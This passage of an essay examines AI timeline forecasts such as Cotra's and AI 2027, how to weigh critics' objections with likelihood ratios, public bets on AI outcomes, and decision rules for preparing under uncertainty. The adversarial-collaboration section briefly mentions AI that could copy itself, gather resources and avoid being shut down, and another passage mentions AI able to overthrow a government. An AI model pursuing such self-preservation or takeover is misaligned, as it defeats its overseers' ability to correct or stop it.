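The figure of 3.6 may not be what Cotra and Davidson expected, because Alexander also gives it as Epoch's measured growth in computing power alone, which a threefold gain in efficiency raises to about 10.7. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reran Davidson's model with Epoch's data, gives about 2.5-fold growth in the original and about 12-fold in the update. The three trends in the simplified calculation also multiply to about 2.5. If 2.5 is the right figure, the original error was larger than Alexander reported.

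The same update also changed an assumption about how much research AI systems could already automate, so faster growth may not account for all of the move to 2030. Its dates for full automation of the economy ranged from 2026 under aggressive assumptions to 2035 under conservative ones. Alexander called 2030 a good result because it agreed with what other forecasters believed in early 2026, but 2030 is itself a forecast. AGI had not arrived, so nobody could yet say how far off Cotra's median was.

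A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. But even at Cotra's slow rate of progress, with the compute required halving every 2.5 years, algorithms should improve 256-fold in twenty years, so the same figure could not have been right in both 2000 and 2020. Like the starting point of the *AI 2027* curve, Cotra's estimate of AI's current efficiency depended very little on how efficient AI was at the time. Alexander wondered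 whether everyone had missed this problem.

Another reader suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that she had relied on almost the only study available, and that her date would still have been too late if she had rounded its result the other way. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened her timelines by changing several other assumptions, so she must have had room to adjust them in 2020. Neither of them could settle what had influenced her. Even if social pressure did influence her, we couldn't infer from that whether her date was too early or too late, because pressure to sound moderate can push a forecast in either direction.

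### How well did the critics do?

A critic can be right about which way a model's date should move without being right about what is wrong with the model, and vice versa. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that Cotra's date should be earlier, but his diagnosis of the model has been less accurate. Cotra assumed that progress would come from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, and most of it did. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or because someone would find something better, and the first of these seems to be happening.

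Alexander thinks the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. That is debatable, since reasoning models have improved considerably faster than earlier models. Yudkowsky's example of Go also concerned the input that turned out to be wrong. By Epoch's figures, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, so he was right that knowledge mattered more than Cotra assumed in her model.

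The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing, it must eventually be enough for AI, even if someone has to simulate the whole of evolution. Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten that the model was still useful for calculating when this would happen. Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. He mentioned the reliance on one paper almost in passing, as a further reason for distrust, but it turned out to be the model's most important fault. He did not say whether correcting it would make the forecast date earlier or later.

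About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research went further and changed the inputs himself. He shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.3–1.6 years, assumed that AI would need less computation than the brain, and almost eliminated the evolution and genome anchors. This moved the median to about 2036. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and hardware, which made the model overconfident. Had she used ranges instead, the model would have given early dates more probability, and a formal test might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms. He later acknowledged that his one change towards later dates, slower progress in hardware, was a mistake.

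| Critic | Diagnosis | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Right that algorithms mattered more; mostly wrong about a new paradigm | Earlier, which looks right |
| Nostalgebraist | Wrong about Moore's law; right about algorithmic progress | None given |
| Hobbhahn | Right about algorithmic progress and overconfidence; wrong about hardware | Earlier, which looks right, though perhaps not early enough |

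Hobbhahn's criticism was the easiest to use because it included corrected numbers, but he also had two more years of data than Cotra. Nostalgebraist gave readers a good reason to trust the model less but no alternative date. Readers who then fell back on Davidson's estimate of a 20% chance of AI by 2100 would have expected AI later, shortly before new evidence suggested it would come sooner.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

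Some critics concluded from the report's faults that there was nothing to worry about. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". These critics reason that because nobody can be sure a model is right, everything is uncertain, and therefore life will go on as normal. In the formula, this means they assign a probability of zero to whatever the model does not cover.

Suppose a reader gives half weight to Cotra's 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and half to a default estimate. The result is 7.5% if the default is zero, 11.5% if it is Davidson's 8%, and 27.5% if it is 40%. The reader doubts Cotra's model equally in all three cases. A default of zero means certainty that transformative AI will not arrive by 2036, which is a very strong forecast, and faults in Cotra's model are not evidence for it.

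Alexander lists other poor objections he heard, such as that probabilities are meaningless or that the forecasters wanted publicity. Some people accused forecasters of putting AGI too far away for anyone to check, and others of putting it close enough that the forecasters would live to see it. Both accusations are about motives, and they imply errors in opposite directions.

Treating doubt as proof that AI is coming soon would be just as mistaken. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested giving equal chances to progress that is slower than the current trend, about on trend, and faster, which would make the chance of AGI within five to ten years about two-thirds. But both the equal chances and the idea that the trend reaches AGI in that time are default assumptions. Another commenter replied that a third "AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest like those after earlier booms,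 might delay AGI by decades. If investors lose patience, that would be a reason to expect AI later, whether or not Cotra had made any mistakes.

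## How much weight should an unsupported objection get?

Few people who reject a dated forecast go through its code, as titotal did. Most just say that it is hype, or that nobody can predict such things. A reader who cannot check the model can treat the objection itself as evidence and weigh it by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone would raise it if the model were unsound divided by the probability that they would raise it if the model were sound.

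In the formula that averages a model with a default forecast, let the weight w be the probability that the model is sound. Let u be the probability that critics would raise a certain objection if the model were unsound, and s the probability that they would raise it if the model were sound. After hearing the objection, the reader should change w to

w × s / [w × s + (1 − w) × u]

In the invented case, the model gives 60% and the default gives 20%, so a reader who gives the model a weight of w = 0.5 starts at 40%. A critic reports that the research group counted some of its data twice. Suppose critics would report such a flaw with probability 0.6 if the model were unsound and 0.2 if it were sound, the latter because critics make mistakes and some flaws are harmless. The model's new weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, and the forecast falls to 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. If someone objects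 instead that predictions are always wrong, the forecast stays at 40%, because people would say this of any model, sound or not.

| What the reader hears | Probability if unsound | Probability if sound | New w | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critic reports a specific flaw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 30% |
| The critic looks for such a flaw and finds none | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 47% |
| "Predictions are always wrong" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40% |

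If a reported flaw lowers trust in a model, a careful search that finds no flaws must raise that trust. Readers seldom hear of such searches because few critics publish a post to report finding nothing wrong.

### Objections that fit any forecast

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer said in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he will take a claim about AI seriously if someone can show him what AI does now, but not if it is a prediction. A critic who follows this rule rejects good forecasts as readily as bad ones, so his rejection of a particular forecast is not evidence against it.

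DeBoer also asks why journalists trust Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has an immense financial stake in the belief that AGI is near. But Amodei would have that stake whether AGI was near or not, so it is a reason to discount his enthusiasm and return to the default forecast, but not to go below it. The charge of hype would be more informative if a critic could show that the stake had changed the forecast, for example by showing that a company gave investors earlier dates than it used in its own planning. Amodei's record gives DeBoer a better argument. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, and it was not. AI did write most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026, so he was too early, but a forecaster who is often too early deserves less trust about dates.

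Experts disagree about nearly every new technology before it arrives, so the size of a disagreement and the reasons for it matter more than the fact that it exists. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers there, discussed why their forecasts differed. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060 and Barnett's was 2035–2040. Erdil gave more weight to AI's slow progress in acting on its own and handling routine physical tasks. A twenty-year gap is a reason to doubt anyone who is certain of the decade, but it doesn't support the view that nothing will happen.

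The range had moved by November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, who was by then at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI will improve itself so rapidly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Patel chose his guests, so these figures do not represent experts in general. Still, anyone who cites this disagreement as a reason to ignore the possibility has to explain why even Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, puts it at around 20%.

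The failure of past forecasts is evidence, but the reader may have used it already. In the invented case, the default of 20% comes from the record of comparable technologies, including those that arrived late. Lowering w because of the same failures would count them twice. The objection is much stronger if the failures belong to the same method. Suppose the group had used its method to give each of ten earlier technologies a 60% chance of arriving on time, and only two did. That result is about 28 times as likely if the true rate is 20% than if it is 60%, so the reader's w should fall from 0.5 to about 0.03, and the forecast to 21%. DeBoer's example is weak evidence about any particular model of AI, because the wild predictions about the Human Genome Project were made by other people using other methods.

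The objection that "all exponentials end" is true whether a trend stops tomorrow or lasts another thirty years. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point". By his account, Pinker, a psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more intelligent, and each time the next generation of models did. Alexander is not neutral, since the same letter accuses Pinker of writing dishonourably about AI. But if a critic would have raised the objection at every stage, it carries no information about the present stage. Pinker could make it informative by naming a limit, such as the supply of training data, and estimating when companies will reach it.

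Lunt complains that the numbers in *AI 2027* are guesses. *AI 2027* estimates how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher by listing four possibilities, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% and waits of zero, two, five and five years respectively. Lunt asks why a figure should be 30% and not 0.001%, and suspects that the forecasters split the probability almost equally because they knew so little.

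That may be right, but sound forecasts of new technology contain guesses too. A critic can make the objection count by showing that the result depends on the guess. The forecasters assumed that the next stage of the scenario would require 19 years of human work and that AI would speed this up 25-fold, so the stage would take about nine months. Lunt mentions a 2.5-fold speed-up as no more arbitrary, and with that figure the stage would take more than seven years. Nostalgebraist's remark about Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was about a guess of this kind.

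### Who is objecting

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, and he answered his readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day, because Jim had one and was not seeing what Patel described. There is no reason to doubt Jim's report, but Patel agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and he expects it to become good at AI research first. So Jim would see much the same at work whether the forecast was right or wrong.

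Another reader, Cindy Wu, thought Patel had skipped a step. Before AI can improve itself, someone has to define measures of progress that it cannot game and find the data to train on. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had worked on, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without other experts. Because Wu gave reasons, readers can weigh this exchange without knowing anything about Wu, whereas they can judge an unsupported objection only by who made it.

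Philosophers of testimony ask when someone's word is a reason to believe something. David Hume argued in 1748 that a report of a miracle deserves belief only if a false report would be even more surprising than the miracle, which is close to comparing likelihoods. Thomas Reid thought people may trust a speaker unless they have a reason not to. His principle cannot settle a dispute over a forecast, because it applies to the forecaster as well as the objector. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each. He warned that the number of experts on one side means little if they are all repeating the same person.

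An expert's objection can therefore be evidence even if she gives no reasons for it. Suppose a chip designer rejects 70% of unsound forecasts about chips and 35% of sound ones. A reader who began with w = 0.5 and learns only that she rejects the group's model should lower w to one-third, and the forecast from 40% to 33%. If a second, equally reliable designer independently rejects the model, the forecast falls to 28%. If the second designer is only repeating the first, it stays at 33%.

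A critic can often be right without being informative. If nine in ten dated forecasts fail, someone who rejects them all will be right 90% of the time but will also reject every correct one.

Lunt admits that the predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* rest on intuition from using AI for programming. Lunt compares this to a mechanic who can tell what is wrong with an engine from its clicking but cannot explain how. The mechanic, however, soon learns whether each diagnosis was right. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where events are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with good feedback. Lunt's intuition meets these conditions for judging what AI can do with a piece of code today, but no forecaster's intuition, including Lunt's, meets them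 for predicting how AI will have changed by 2027.

Sometimes the objector knows as much as the forecaster. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident. Adam Elga, another philosopher, holds that people should give an equal's view the same weight as their own. Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts, so a friend who did the sum correctly need not give the other's answer equal weight.

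A reader who gave Erdil and Kokotajlo equal weight would arrive at 35% or slightly more. But the two have also explained where they differ. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips, and Kokotajlo thinks it probably could. Someone able to judge that question can form a better estimate than the average of the two.

### The same test for the forecast

If the research group would have published about 60% whether or not the technology was near, its figure is no more informative than the charge of hype. Ruthenis saw this risk in *AI 2027*, since a model may only reflect its makers' intuitions.

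Precision can make a forecast seem better supported than it is. Lunt imagines telling people that a death will occur on 5 January 2073, at three seconds past 4:18 pm, and warning them that the prediction is highly uncertain. Even with the warning, the date would sound well founded. Lunt thinks the 193 pages of research behind *AI 2027* had a similar effect, but admits to not having read them all. In a 2008 experiment, Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy told people a product's retail price and asked them to estimate what it really cost. People's estimates stayed closer to the retail price when it was precise than when it was round, although the extra digits gave them no reason to.

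Even a worthless number can influence people. In an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found a similar effect among professionals. They asked estate agents to inspect and value a house, and gave different agents different listing prices. The difference between the agents' valuations was about 41% of the difference between the listing prices, though few agents mentioned the listing price as an influence.

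If a published forecast had as strong a pull, a critic who would otherwise have said 20% would say 36% after reading the group's 60%. The group could then mistake the critic's figure for partial agreement. Critics can avoid this by writing down their own figure before they read the forecast.

An objection stated in words is no more reliable than one stated in numbers, since a critic who calls a forecast "very unlikely" may mean 2% or 25%. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase told him they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar problem with sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%. Readers generally took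 such phrases to be less extreme than their official meanings, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase helped.

### Cheap ways to state a view

A critic does not need a model to make a claim others can check. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. These three estimates were enough to show what he expected and how unsure he was.

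Erdil gave Patel a median of 2040 for full automation, as well as his figure for an intelligence explosion. His earlier median for growth above 5%, a much less dramatic event, was at least fifteen years later than that, so readers can see that his view has changed a lot. The figures also let readers score the debate. If the explosion comes before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. If it does not, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did.

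Listing milestones is even easier. Lunt published about twenty for the end of 2027, without probabilities. One was that AI would generate no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so that prediction failed more than a year before its deadline. The failure also counts against Lunt's reason for expecting a plateau, which was that language models are poor at the "deep thinking" that produces new ideas. Other predictions are still open, including that AI will not have fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo thinks that automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

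A milestone is useful only if the two sides expect different results. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would beat a wide variety of video games it had not played before, and Erdil expects it to beat any game on the Steam store by then, so success would fit both views. Robots are a better test because Erdil also expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Lunt predicted no useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations.

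DeBoer chose to offer Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be normal three years later. *zeshen's shortform* lists the 17 conditions that must all hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, GDP must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its starting level, and no official category of occupation may have lost half its jobs. zeshen sided with deBoer on everything except the occupations, and made that exception because some categories are small. zeshen needed only one sentence to say this because deBoer had already written the questions.

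Good conditions are hard to write. DeBoer explained in a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy* that he had to allow for disasters unrelated to AI, like the one that had pushed unemployment to 15% a few years before. He could therefore win after an unprecedented economic upheaval, or lose because of one small occupation. Even if each of the 17 conditions had an independent 97% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 60% of the time. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put his chance at 61% in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and gave one condition alone only a 71% chance in a companion market, *Will the US economy still be normal*. Kling, an economist, also estimated about 60%, leaving out the occupations, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years. A win for deBoer in 2029 would therefore be little evidence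 for his longer-term scepticism.

According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander wanted a ten-year bet instead, which deBoer saw as a retreat from an extravagant claim. Alexander's later probabilities suggest a simpler explanation. They imply only about a 30% chance of AGI by February 2029, so he should refuse an even-money bet that depended on it. The chance rises to slightly over half by February 2036.

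The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on terms more easily in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. The terms also count only human beings as persons.

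The odds imply a probability of 20%, but they only set a limit on each side's estimate. If both care only about money, MacAskill should accept at any probability above 20% and Moll at any below it. A bettor's estimate can be far from the implied probability. In Remmelt and Marcus's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the odds implied about 17%, while Remmelt, who was betting on a crash, put the chance at roughly 25%.

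### When a number is too much to ask

The size of a bet also depends on things other than belief. Two others joined MacAskill's side of the growth bet with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them. Ho's stake doesn't show that he is five times as confident as Moll, since he may be richer. Money would also be worth less to the winners if everyone suddenly became much better off.

The problem is worse if the forecast is that everyone will die, because the winner could never collect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) solves this by having the optimist pay first. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. If Colburn expects to repay, the bet is a loan at about 19% a year or more, so accepting it might show a fear of extinction or just a need for cash. Caplan also argues that people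 who took such fears seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But they might prefer to spend those years trying to prevent the disaster, and many would not want to leave their families in debt if they were wrong.

Another reason not to demand an alternative forecast is that a critic may lack the expertise to make one. A statistician can find a mistake in how a forecaster fitted a curve without knowing anything about chips or AI companies. If reporting the mistake required giving a date for AGI, the statistician would have to keep quiet or make up a date. An invented date would add no evidence and could anchor other readers. Titotal avoided that risk by refusing to publish an alternative, and the faults titotal found count just as much in the likelihood test without one.

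For some questions, though, precise numbers are informative. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 890,000 forecasts from a world politics tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies and rounded them to broader categories, like those that analysts express in words. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But the questions typically had answers within months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has had comparable practice at predicting when AGI will arrive.

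### Tournaments and adversarial collaborations

People who express their disagreement in numbers do not necessarily come to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Few changed their minds over the months of argument. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

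One of the tournament's short-term questions was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance on average and experts 8.6%, so the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, though both groups were far too sceptical. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was not closely related to how much long-term risk they saw. A good record on questions about the next three years was therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

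The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in 2023, a group of 11 people worried about AI and a group of 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The best short-term question they found was whether evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even that question would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

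When the organisers asked instead about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Both groups thought AI might well lead to such an outcome, and much of their disagreement was about how soon.

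## Must people who have to decide use the least bad forecast?

Forecasters can disagree about a date for years, but a government or a company may have to decide whether to prepare before anyone knows who is right. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their model as the "least bad" one available, and that defence seems stronger when a decision is due. Economists have long defended imperfect models in a similar way.

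In a price theory textbook first published in 1942, George Stigler wrote that "it takes a theory to beat a theory". He argued that if a theory is right 51% of the time, people should use it until a better one comes along. In 2011 the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent adopted the same rule for models. Munger (2022) quotes both in *It Takes a Model to Beat a Model* and remarks that economists often repeat the maxim but rarely justify it. He uses the maxim to explain why critics of mainstream macroeconomics have had so little effect on governments.

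### Influence and truth

Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, reject modelling an economy through totals such as GDP and employment. Munger compares such modelling to mixing ten colours of paint and then theorising about the resulting grey. The Austrians also say that the relationships between these totals change too fast for any model to capture, and that attempts to smooth out booms and recessions tend to make them worse.

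Munger considers this critique largely correct but politically useless. During a recession, an Austrian economist tells a politician that earlier policies made the recession so deep, while a mainstream economist provides a model and an estimate of the benefits of the politician's favourite spending plan.

That explains why politicians prefer the mainstream economist, but it is not evidence that her estimates are right, and Munger calls the mainstream view inaccurate. His history also suggests that having a rival model may not be enough to influence policy. Public choice theorists, who study how voters, officials and interest groups pursue their own ends, had a model of what governments would do with economic policy, but by his account they had little effect on policy either.

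### Right 51% of the time

Stigler's argument works for someone who must answer a series of yes-or-no questions, could otherwise do no better than toss a coin, and loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. If each answer wins or loses a dollar, someone using a theory that is right 51% of the time gains two cents per question on average. But if each wrong answer costs $1.10, they lose about three cents per question on average and should decline the questions if they can.

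Beating a coin flip is also the wrong test for most forecasts of new technology. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who predicts every January that it won't arrive that year will be right far more than 51% of the time, but their forecasts would never prompt anyone to prepare. A forecast's value to a decision-maker depends on what they would do differently because of it.

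### The threshold for acting

Suppose a city would lose an amount L if a technology arrived before the city had prepared, and that preparing costs C and averts the whole loss. If the probability of arrival is p, the expected loss without preparation is p × L. Preparing is worthwhile if this is more than C, or in other words if

p > C/L

In the invented case, a reader lowered their forecast from 40% to 30% after reading a report of a specific flaw. Suppose L is $100 million. If preparing costs $25 million, the threshold is 1/4 and the city should prepare at either figure, so the objection doesn't change the decision even if it is sound. If preparing costs $33.3 million, the threshold is 1/3 and the same objection reverses the decision, because the city should prepare at 40% but not at 30%.

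Even then, ignoring the objection would not cost the city much. If 30% is the right figure, the city would spend $33.3 million to avoid an expected loss of $30 million, and so lose $3.3 million on average. The mistake would be expensive only if the right probability were far from the threshold.

Most precautions only reduce the risk of a loss. If preparing lowers the probability of the loss from p to q, the city should prepare if (p − q) × L is more than C. Both p and q must also be probabilities of the event that causes the loss. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* plans around the point at which AI changes civilisation dramatically, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable, because the upheaval would probably disrupt any plan whose benefits were due later.

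The loss may be harder to estimate than the date. If preparing costs $25 million and the loss could be between $50 million and $500 million, the threshold for preparing could be anywhere from a 50% chance of arrival to a 5% chance. The city might then learn more by studying the loss than by settling whether the chance of arrival is 30% or 40%.

### When a bad model is worse than none

Munger thinks the claim that a bad model is worse than no model is hard to defend, because nobody can specify what would have happened without the model. But the comparison is possible in a simple case. Suppose preparing costs the city $50 million, which is worthwhile at the research group's 60% but not at the default of 20%. If a critic has shown that the group's argument gives no reason to depart from the default, 20% is the best estimate left. A city that follows the model anyway spends $50 million to avoid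 an expected loss of $20 million, so it is on average $30 million worse off than if nobody had built the model.

If preparing cost $10 million or $70 million instead, the city would make the same choice with or without the bad model, so the model would do no harm. But a model can also do harm by giving false confidence. A city that is sure a technology will arrive within a year of 2030 has no reason to watch for it in 2027 or to save money for 2036.

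A forecasting model can displace a better default assumption for decades. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, the economist Paul Samuelson put Soviet national output at about half of America's and projected that, because it was growing faster, it might overtake America's between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. Readers would have done better to assume that the Soviet economy would stay well behind.

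In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debts above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians in Europe and America cited their work in support of spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries. They also objected to missing years of data and to how Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted the countries. With their corrections, the economies had grown by 2.2% a year on average. They did not need a rival theory of debt and growth to show that the original figure was wrong. It is less clear whether that figure did more harm than having no figure, for the reason Munger gives: many of the politicians might have cut spending anyway.

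### Deciding without a single probability

Some people think that decisions about a new technology should not be based on any single probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. A city that faces this kind of uncertainty needs a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

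One such rule is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of preparing is a cost of C, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of L, so the city prepares whenever C is less than L. The rule ignores probability, so the city would prepare even for a technology that will almost certainly never exist.

A less extreme rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. If the city prepares and the technology does not arrive, its regret is C. If it does nothing and the technology arrives, its regret is L − C. Under this rule, the city should prepare if C is less than L − C, that is, if C/L is below 1/2.

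Imprecise probabilities are a compromise in which the city uses a range, such as 20% to 60%, instead of a single figure. If C/L is below 20%, preparing has the better expected result at every probability in the range, and if C/L is above 60%, doing nothing does. In between, the range alone does not determine which choice is better. A cautious city might judge each plan by its worst expected result in the range, which would mean acting as if the probability were 60%.

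| How the city decides | It prepares if C/L is below |
|---|---|
| A single probability of 30% | 30% |
| Smallest possible regret | 50% |
| Worst expected result for a range of 20–60% | 60% |
| Least bad worst outcome | 100% |

None of these rules is neutral. A city that minimises its largest regret makes the same choice here as one that believes the probability is 50%, even though it has stated no probability. The city also has to choose the range of probabilities, and if it includes the group's 60% only because the group published it, an unsupported forecast can still determine the outcome.

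Adam Elga raised a different problem for imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose someone puts the probability that a technology will arrive by 2030 at 20–60%. They are offered a bet that wins $14 if it does not arrive and loses $12 if it does. They may refuse, because at 60% they would lose money on average. They may also refuse the opposite bet, which wins $14 if the technology arrives and loses $12 if it does not, because at 20% they would again lose money on average. Yet anyone who took both bets would make $2 whatever happened. Defenders can answer that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will take them together, but that person is then no longer judging each bet on its own.

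### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a procedure called robust decision making, which leaves probability until late in the analysis. The analysts first ask the people in charge what they want to achieve, what plans they are considering and what they don't know. They then use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions its failures share. They revise the plans to cope with those conditions and test them again. Finally, they calculate how probable the remaining dangers would have to be for a different plan to be better.

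In the 2000s RAND tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan this way. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced the water the agency could import, and less rain than expected soaked into the ground. The agency could therefore consider additions, such as using water more efficiently, without first agreeing on how likely a dry future was.

The city in the invented case might have a plan of this kind too. It could prepare in stages, spending $20 million now and more only if the technology seemed close. The total costs, in millions of dollars, might be as follows:

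| Plan | Technology arrives by the end of 2030 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare in stages | 60 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

Preparing in stages is never more than $20 million worse than the best choice, whereas either of the other plans could be $50 million worse. It costs least on average if the probability of arrival is between one-third and three-quarters, so a city that chooses it doesn't have to settle whether the probability is 40% or 60%. The city still needs to know whether the probability is as low as 20%, because doing nothing would then cost $20 million on average and preparing in stages $28 million.

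### The reply to titotal

Titotal wanted people to choose plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face". *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that doing nothing is also a bet. People who reject a bad model still act on another, usually unstated, model, such as the belief that staying in their present job is best. The reply argues that if the future of AI is extremely uncertain, there must be a fair chance of AGI within most people's lifetimes, and that most people are doing far too little about it.

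According to the reply, people seem to have responded to forecasts like *AI 2027* by moving into AI safety work, saving more money, or putting off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. It calls these reasonable hedges because none would do irreversible damage if AGI took decades. That is true of most of them, but people who put off having children can't always have them later. Someone deciding whether to wait three years has good reason to care whether the forecast is any better than a guess.

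There may also be no plan that works well across the range of possible dates. According to *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, someone in AI policy who expects AGI within a few years might seek allies in the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing some of each could be poor preparation for both cases. Even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive is then valuable, because it can settle which course to take.

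This is a good argument for looking at rough evidence, but it doesn't make a guess count as evidence. If the model is only a guess, people who urgently need to choose between the two careers would still have to rely on a default forecast or on other evidence, such as the measured speed-up in AI research.

Titotal's advice therefore depends on some view of what is likely, though not on a probability for every year. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under "profound uncertainty", explicitly assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. It argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern such AI now because doing so will take years. A reader who thought the chance was one in a million would have little reason to accept the proposal.

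### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

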